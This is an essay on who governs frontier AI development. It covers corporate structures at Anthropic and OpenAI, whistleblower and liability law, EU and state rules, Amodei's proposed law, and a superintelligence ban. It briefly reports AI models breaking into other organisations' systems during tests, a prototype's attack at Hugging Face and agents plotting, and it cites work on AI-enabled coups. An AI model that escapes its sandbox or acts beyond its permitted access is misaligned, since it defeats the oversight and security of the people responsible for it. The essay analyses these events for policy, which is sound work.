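### What a public benefit corporation has to do

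In an ordinary company, directors who put off a profitable release may have to defend themselves to angry shareholders. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, directors can reply that the law requires them to weigh the public's interests too. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, even if shareholders lose money in the near term.

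The law protects cautious directors much better than it restrains reckless ones. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balanced competing interests, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives for Anthropic's listing, that stake would have been worth $30 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, which at Anthropic's listing price of $83 is about 24,000 shares. Anthropic shareholders with that many have been able to sue since 19 November.

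Shareholders who sued the directors of a Delaware public benefit company over a model release would probably lose. Delaware courts accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and didn't choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. A board that read a worrying risk report, discussed it and released the model anyway could often meet that standard. A company can also give up its public benefit status if its board and a majority of shareholder votes agree, unless its charter requires more.

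### Who controls Anthropic since its listing

Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *the long term benefit trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. Their power comes from a single special share that lets them elect and remove directors, but they don't run the company themselves.

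*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that before the listing, the trust elected four of the seven directors. But one of its four seats was empty in October, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

The listing gave Anthropic's seven founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders can therefore choose three directors by themselves, while the trust chooses another three.

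The seventh board seat matters most. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can only nominate the seventh director, although most accounts say that it controls a majority of the board. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. Stock-exchange rules normally reserve seats on it for independent directors, but they exempt companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

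Suppose the trustees decide that January's training run is too dangerous and Amodei disagrees. They can't dismiss him or order him to stop. They can replace three directors with people who would vote to stop the run, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with Amodei, they can't replace that director without the committee's consent. The run might be over before they settle the matter.

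The trustees don't have to prove anything before they act, which is an advantage when evidence is limited. But the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic must show the trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly refers decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

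The trust's power isn't permanent either. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could check the trustees, though the required majority grew over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in his newsletter thezvi, reads the new prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Google and Amazon hold shares without ordinary votes, so they can't easily push the trustees aside. The trust is therefore well protected against outside investors but not against the founders, whose decisions it would most need to check.

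One merit of founder control is that investors impatient for a release can't outvote the founders. But shareholders sometimes ask for more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Anthropic's founders could ignore shareholders like those as easily as impatient ones. Founders also hold most of the voting power at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and those companies have no trust to check them.

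The listing may have helped the public more by forcing Anthropic to disclose information. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has to write it more carefully than a blog post. According to the news site Freedom Bunker, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. The prospectus also revealed in late October that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run by more than a month. Investors could therefore have known about the delay before they bought shares, which weakens the argument that the delay can't have helped to sell the shares.

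### The OpenAI Foundation and the lesson of November 2023

OpenAI's board tried to use its ultimate power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had no duty to make money for investors, so the law seemed to support them. But Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and most of the staff, many of whom held valuable equity, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

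An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a board that stopped a dangerous model. It does show that a board can have the right to dismiss a chief executive and still lose if the staff and the company that supplies its computers reject the decision. Anthropic's top lawyer told worried clients that the same thing couldn't happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trust gives Anthropic a more orderly way to change its board. But Anthropic's employees, too, own valuable shares, and since the listing they have also had special votes.

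OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing from an internal advisory group. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision without having to show that the model broke any of OpenAI's rules.

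A committee that can delay one model may be more useful than a board that can dismiss the chief executive, because employees are less likely to revolt over a delay. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had asked for two delays and met no resistance, which gives this some support. But the committee's explicit power is over releases, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it isn't clear that the committee could have stopped that test.

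Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled" with so much profit in prospect. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends the company's meetings without a vote. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. If they weakened the committee, the main outsiders who could object are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who made the committee's powers a condition of the restructuring.

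### Employees who report danger

None of these bodies can act on a danger it hasn't heard about. Employees are often the first to see one, but they have a lot to lose by reporting it. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, put departing employees' shares at stake.

California's SB 53 has protected some employees of AI developers since January 2026. An employee may report to the state or federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with power to investigate, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have punished her anyway. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report danger internally, and give them monthly updates on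 the company's response.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who found AI agents plotting on a message board might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. The law also can't easily undo damage to a career. A researcher who wins her case after three years may find that nobody else in a small industry wants to hire her.

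Federal securities law gives people a stronger incentive to report deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in a successful case worth more than $1 million. If it collected $100 million from a developer that had lied to investors about a break-in, the person who reported it could receive at least $10 million, which might outweigh the shares she lost. The programme covers only deception, so an employee whose company is honest about a reckless plan gets nothing for reporting it.

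### State and European law

Three of the main laws on frontier developers work in similar ways, though their penalties differ greatly.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main threshold** | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and annual revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Much the same | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on new models | Similar | Test models, reduce the largest risks and secure the models against theft |
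| **Reporting incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, but no official has to approve a training run or a release. New York's legislature voted to forbid releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the act much closer to California's.

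California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, so some officials now learn about systems that the public never sees. But the state judges the companies by frameworks that the companies write themselves. thezvi points out that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote one document to comply with the law and kept its older policy alongside it.

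Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits, which should make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules for long. Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat showed. A year is also a long time between audits in this industry. An auditor who came every December would have reached OpenAI five months after the Hugging Face attack.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or make the company withdraw it from the European market. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the computing threshold if it judges the model equally capable. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have struggled to stop OpenAI's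 July test. The Commission also can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Legislators can take all these powers away. Congress is the biggest threat to the state laws because it could override them, whether or not it replaced them with something stronger.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. The White House Accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September calls for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Accord or order it to stop a training run, and any company can withdraw.

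InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but thinks it isn't enough, because a single company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. The Accord could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might be deceiving its customers or investors, which is illegal even if the original promise was voluntary. After an accident, victims could also argue that a careful company would have done what its competitors had all agreed to do. Kierans and colleagues make a similar argument about voluntary technical standards, which courts can use to decide what was reasonable.

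### When a fine is large enough

A company that thinks only about money will keep a rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that someone catches it breaking the rule, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $70 billion could gain $10 billion by releasing a model before finishing the tests. The largest European fine, 3% of revenue, would be $2.1 billion. The company would come out $7.9 billion ahead even if it were certain to pay.

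| Chance of paying the fine | Fine needed to deter | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | 14% |
| 50% | $20 billion | 29% |
| 25% | $40 billion | 57% |
| 10% | $100 billion | 143% |

The state fines are far too small for a breach like this. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

A fine set as a percentage of past revenue also lags behind a company that is growing fast. According to thezvi's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion, but only $35 billion in the twelve months to September. A 3% fine would be about $2 billion at the annual rate but about $1 billion on the twelve-month revenue. The Commission uses revenue from the previous financial year, which was lower still.

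The $10 billion gain is an assumption, and many breaches are worth much less. A company gains little by reporting an incident two weeks late, so even a $1 million fine and some bad publicity might deter that. Regulators can also fine a company for several violations at once.

Taking away the gain can deter a company more than raising the fine. Suppose the early release would earn its $10 billion evenly over ten months, but the Commission could force the company to withdraw the model after one. The gain would fall to $1 billion, and a $2.1 billion fine would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above 48%. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators raise that chance by making violations more likely to be discovered.

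### Suing a developer

People can also sue a developer that injures them. They usually have to show that it was careless and that this caused the harm. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues cite, later expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. It is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do.

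Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $3 billion and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model kills a million people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would be a harm of $10 trillion, so the delay would prevent an expected harm of $10 billion. That is more than the delay would cost, so the developer ought to wait. If courts made it pay for all the harm it caused, waiting would also be cheaper for the developer.

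They can't make it pay that much. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, and its shareholders aren't liable for anything beyond that. A thousandth of that is $1.5 billion, which is less than the delay would cost. A developer that cared only about money would therefore release the model, even though the delay is worth more than three times its cost. Lawyers call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof".

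Liability can't deter developers from causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. Smaller disasters can also be hard to take to court. If a gang attacks hospitals with the help of several companies' models, the victims may never find out which model enabled the attack, and the evidence of carelessness may be inside a company in another country. The European Commission proposed making such claims easier to prove but abandoned its plan in early 2025.

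The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way round the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. If there were typically 1,000 such incidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each would carry an extra charge of $10 billion. A charge that large would have given OpenAI a strong reason to examine its sandboxes carefully. But nobody knows whether the right number is 1,000 or 50,000, and the US Supreme Court rarely accepts punitive damages of more than about nine times the victim's actual loss. Weil's idea would probably need a new law, and even that might not survive a constitutional challenge.

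Lawsuits are still useful when a harm leaves survivors and a solvent company to sue. Meta's $18 billion settlement is more than eight times the $2.1 billion fine in the example above. They also force people to answer questions under oath, which is how the public learned about the delays Kolter's committee had requested.

Legislators can weaken liability by protecting companies that follow the rules. Amodei opposes this and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. He is right that regulations will miss some dangers. But he also wants liability to depend on fault, which victims will often struggle to prove when the developer holds the evidence. Congress could make the developer prove it was careful, or make it pay for certain harms regardless of fault, as many American states do with blasting.

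### What insurance can add

A law that required developers to buy insurance would give insurers a financial stake in how safely developers work. An insurer could refuse to cover a training run until the developer fixed its sandbox, and without cover the run couldn't legally start. Even if the insurer agreed to cover the run, the premium would give the developer a reason to be careful. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss should cost about $10 million a year to insure, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Halving the risk would save the developer about $5 million a year.

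Nobody has the accident records to price insurance against an AI catastrophe with confidence. An insurer also can't pay out more than it has, so it would cap its coverage far below the cost of a catastrophe. Ordinary insurance works because accidents happen to different customers at different times, but one escaped model could produce claims from thousands of customers in a day.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives American nuclear plant operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute to a common fund. But the law caps the industry's liability at the combined total of the insurance and the fund, about $16 billion. A similar fund might give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to share safety techniques and complain about a reckless rival.

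Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap ensures quick compensation but doesn't limit the damage. Price-Anderson's limit would cover only 1,600 deaths at $10 million each. Above that limit, a developer would have no more financial reason to prevent a large disaster than a small one. Compulsory insurance is worth having for accidents of up to tens of billions of dollars, as long as legislators don't accept a low cap in exchange.

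### Amodei's five principles for a law

Fines and lawsuits come after the event. Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that could stop a developer beforehand. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Diario TI sets out its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments:** A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
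2. **Testing and audits:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit:** After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
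5. **Pacing:** Regulators could block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

States could go further than the federal law in most areas. The principles would be a big change from current law, mainly because the second and fifth would let someone outside the company stop a model that the company never meant to sell.

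The speed limit is the newest idea. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. It would limit how often each generation of models could help build the next, though the company could still use its previous model for research. Even if a model could design and train its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about 24.

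A company might get round the limit by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait.

Some critics find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence outright. Amodei doesn't say what levels of ability should trigger the fifth principle, so readers can't tell whether it would have stopped any model so far. thezvi supports the required risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The power to block a model gives the plan some force, provided the regulator can also reject a bad report and doesn't have to prove the model is dangerous.

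Anthropic's lobbying has raised doubts too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes. Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden state laws, according to Diario TI, though Amodei now says states should be free to go further. If Anthropic means what the essay says, it should publicly withdraw that part of the draft.

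Others fear that the plan would protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules which only firms with many lawyers can follow would let those firms write the rules and shut everyone else out. Licensed testing could have that effect, since it might be very expensive for a newcomer just as it caught up. The objection is weaker against the speed limit. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the rule would narrow the gap by delaying the leader up to three months without delaying its followers.

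Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government could block a company for annoying the president, or let a favoured one proceed. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, letting courts review each order quickly, and having orders expire unless the agency renewed them with fresh evidence.

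An agency might also never use its powers, especially under a president who dismisses safety warnings. The 60- to 90-day wait has an advantage here, because Congress could write it into law as a fixed minimum. It would then apply to every qualifying model without an official having to decide, under pressure, to stop a particular company.

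## Who should decide how far development goes

Even if a developer had never broken a promise, showed evaluators everything and held back every model it couldn't show to be safe, the public would be safe only because the company's leaders wanted it to be. The public could do little if those leaders or their successors changed their minds. If that dependence is wrong in itself, making the developer more trustworthy won't fix it.

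### Why good conduct doesn't end domination

Philip Pettit, who set out conditions for holding a company responsible, calls this kind of dependence *domination*. He argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. One of his later examples is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and forbids her almost nothing, but under nineteenth-century law he could have forbidden much more. If he became kinder, her life would be more pleasant, but she would still depend on his permission.

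Pettit accepts power when the people subject to it control it. Suppose I give a friend the key to my drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If I beg for it tonight and she refuses, she is interfering with me, but on my own instructions. Similarly, a safety agency can restrict people without dominating them if those people share control of its rules and can challenge its orders.

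A developer's restraint can also be an exercise of power. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, it chose the forty or so companies that could use it. The choice may have been sensible, but everyone else had software to protect too and nobody to appeal to.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere, so someone with a reliably kind master is nearly free. Pettit replies that Nora could then make herself freer by flattering her husband, which seems absurd. Thomas Simpson raises a harder problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), which is that nobody escapes domination completely because enough neighbours acting together could overpower anyone. But domination can still come in degrees, and a person is less exposed if thousands of people would have to combine to endanger her than if one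 board could vote to do so.

The likelihood of harm matters too. Most people would rather live under the power of a careful company than die because an elected government was careless, so whoever decides how far AI development goes has to be competent as well as accountable.

### Companies that set their own limits

Karpf (2026) answers the title question of *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* with "not Dario Amodei". He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions first. He also thinks that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them as soon as they got in its way.

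Karpf also predicts that embedded evaluators will be either outmatched or compromised. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk to eventually apply for the better-paid job. If the company's investors pay her as much as its staff, she depends on them for her income. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

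Karpf goes too far in saying that this sort of monitoring doesn't work without government force. He wrote before Anthropic published its terms for METR, which takes no fee for assessing risk and has since publicly corrected the company. His worry about evaluators taking jobs at the companies they assess is still a good one. Evaluators could agree not to work for a company for two years after assessing it, though that would make good evaluators harder to hire.

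Ramos cares more about who decides than about anyone's motives. She argues that companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones assessing its risks and deciding how much risk a society accepts. Assessing risk is a different task from deciding how much to accept. A company's engineers may know better than anyone whether a model can escape its sandbox, but their opinion on whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe is worth a faster cure for cancer deserves no more weight than a farmer's.

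80,000 Hours points out that each company currently decides which abilities are dangerous, grades its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. Ramos thinks that if a government, rather than a company, called for a slowdown, people would be less likely to suspect a commercial motive. They might suspect a political one, but they could at least vote against the government.

### An industry-run standards body

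Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, has proposed an oversight body that would combine company and government control. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

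The plan now taking shape is weaker. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

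The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how the authority would enforce these rules. FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A developer could leave a voluntary body that ruled against it. Meta also isn't expected to be covered at first.

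The names under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the companies hadn't approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but if either took the job while keeping their present one, they would be helping to write rules for a company they also help check or govern.

### Six candidates and four tests

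The table compares who might decide how much risk to accept and whether a particular model stays within that limit.

| | Competence | Independence from developers | Accountability to those affected | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Highest on their own models | None | Mainly to investors and customers | Complete over their own models, none over rivals' |
| **Industry-run standards body** | High | Low while developers fund and run it | Slight | Only over members, who can leave |
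| **National agency** | Good if it can hire experts | Fair, but companies lobby it and hire its staff | Indirect, and only to its own citizens | Strong at home if the law allows |
| **Elected legislature** | Low on technical detail | Exposed to lobbying and donations | Direct, but only to its own voters | Strongest at home, but slow |
| **International body** | Depends on the experts that states lend it | Fair, but powerful states can protect their companies | Widest, but very indirect | Weak unless the United States and China agree |
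| **Citizens' assembly** | Low at first, better after hearing experts | High, because a lottery picks the members | Members resemble the public, but voters can't remove them | None of its own |

National agencies have the best mix of expertise and power, but they can fall short on both. Some members of the group planning the standards body doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office, has the resources it needs. The government can still act quickly. Axios reported in July that officials had improvised rules twice that summer, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* adds that the White House had temporarily banned exports of the two Anthropic models. Improvised rules may prevent harm, but they give companies little warning and the public little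 chance to object.

Legislators can decide how much danger the public should face without knowing how a model works, just as they can limit pollution without being chemists. But it is hard to get them to decide. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, senators left for their pre-election break without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, then proposed federal standards and independent audits before release.

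Citizens' assemblies have helped with hard questions before. Ninety-nine randomly chosen Irish citizens spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence about abortion, and most favoured legalising it. Voters agreed by about two to one in a 2018 referendum. But politicians can ignore an assembly. President Macron promised to submit a French climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

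Nobody on the list should do the whole job. A legislature should decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally after a citizens' assembly has considered it. An agency should judge whether each model stays within the limit and be able to stop those that don't. Companies and their standards body can supply tests and evidence, which they know most about.

### The Trump administration and companies that ask for rules

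The present US government has mostly declined that role. President Trump responded to Amodei's September warning by saying that the dangers "won't happen" and that the United States must stay ahead of China, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. In June he had signed an order that set up a process for companies to show the government their models before release, but the process is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

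His officials have done more with the White House Accord than its critics might have expected. On 3 December, they met the six companies that signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to aim for a meeting by the end of January at which independent directors would review their compliance. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the promises still can't be enforced.

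Trump won an election, so he has a better claim than the head of any AI company to decide that the United States should develop AI quickly. Voters can punish his party if they disagree. But a president's refusal to regulate isn't the same as a decision by Congress that the risk is acceptable, and his election gave him no authority to accept that risk for Canadians.

Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were asking for rules, and thought their requests looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. His suspicion fits the economist George Stigler's argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Such *regulatory capture* needn't involve bribes. Each company in an industry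 can gain or lose a lot from a rule and will pay experts to influence it, while the cost to each member of the public is usually too small to notice.

Vance's suspicion is a good reason to read every proposed rule carefully, but not to reject them all. Companies can also profit from persuading a government to do nothing. Huang sells chips to AI developers and Zuckerberg runs an AI developer, so their opposition to the White House order was no more disinterested than Amodei's support for regulation.

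### When the government is the danger

A government that isn't captured can still misuse AI. China's police have combined cameras, checkpoints and phone data to pick out Uyghurs in Xinjiang for investigation and detention. In early 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal protected the public in that case. Anyone who wants elected governments to control everything the companies do has to explain who would have refused instead.

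More capable AI would make this worse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders trying to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and have sometimes failed because they refused. A leader with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials wouldn't need their obedience. The same would be true of an executive who secretly controlled those systems, so leaving the power with companies isn't a solution either.

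The law should therefore keep the power to stop a model separate from the power to use it. An agency that can block a training run doesn't need a copy of the model for the police or army. Congress could forbid such copies and require a public vote before any military use of a model too dangerous to release. Courts would have to be willing to enforce those limits against a president, which nobody can guarantee.

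### The case for prohibition

Another way to keep superintelligence out of the wrong hands is to forbid everyone to build it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to do this on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

- **A permanent ban:** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- **A temporary pause:** Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.
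- **A new department:** The agency would have cabinet rank, monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties:** People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".
- **Foreign policy:** The United States would seek a worldwide ban through treaties, allies and export controls.

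How much the bill would ban depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. The summary includes any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, that might already cover models on sale. A later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds people in most domains. In both versions, the bill would also ban AI that could overthrow the government or disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

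Common Dreams quotes two supporters of a ban, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulating models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks that Amodei's waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Some people building AI agree that slowing down isn't enough. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters.

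A worldwide ban would also be the most direct way to prevent domination, because no company or government would control a superintelligence. But new abilities can appear without warning, so a company might discover only after training a system that it was illegal. The pause would reduce that danger by stopping companies earlier, but it would also give the new department great power over research.

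Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first is a weaker objection to a ban that China joins, and the bill tells the government to seek one. His appeal to AI's benefits is strongest against making the ban permanent. MIRI's proposed halt would end once researchers could show how to build superintelligence safely, whereas this bill would outlaw even a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it would be better to write the conditions for ending it into the law, so that people who want to lift it know what they have to prove.

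The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it did, developers who disagreed could campaign for its repeal, but they would have no grounds to complain that the decision was theirs to make.

### The case for keeping development open

Pettit describes two ways to protect people from domination. A constitution can restrain the powerful, or everybody can have enough power to defend themselves. The second provides the best political argument for open AI development. If anyone can download a strong model, no company can cut off their access or change the terms, and researchers anywhere can look for faults in it. Some people fear that the three companies' standards authority would become a barrier to open-source developers, who would have little say in its rules.

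Requiring permission can also do harm that nobody notices. Newspapers report the deaths when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, but when it wrongly blocks a useful one, the patients who die usually never learn that a drug might have saved them. AI regulators could become too cautious for the same reason.

Giving everyone equal power protects people only if defending is about as easy as attacking. A thousand hospitals could all run good models and still lose to one gang that found a single weakness, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Openness is therefore a good policy for models well behind the frontier, because defenders have had time to prepare for what those models can do, but it makes much less sense for the newest ones. Hassabis's framework draws the line in roughly the right place, because it exempts weaker models and tests frontier models whether they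 are open or closed.

### What opinion polls can show

Americans are uneasy about how fast AI is moving. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research institute. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll published in October by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. Both pollsters questioned American adults and normally recruit their panels by choosing home addresses at random.

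| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| AP-NORC | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 42% good, 57% bad |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Whether the growth of AI brings a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% yes |

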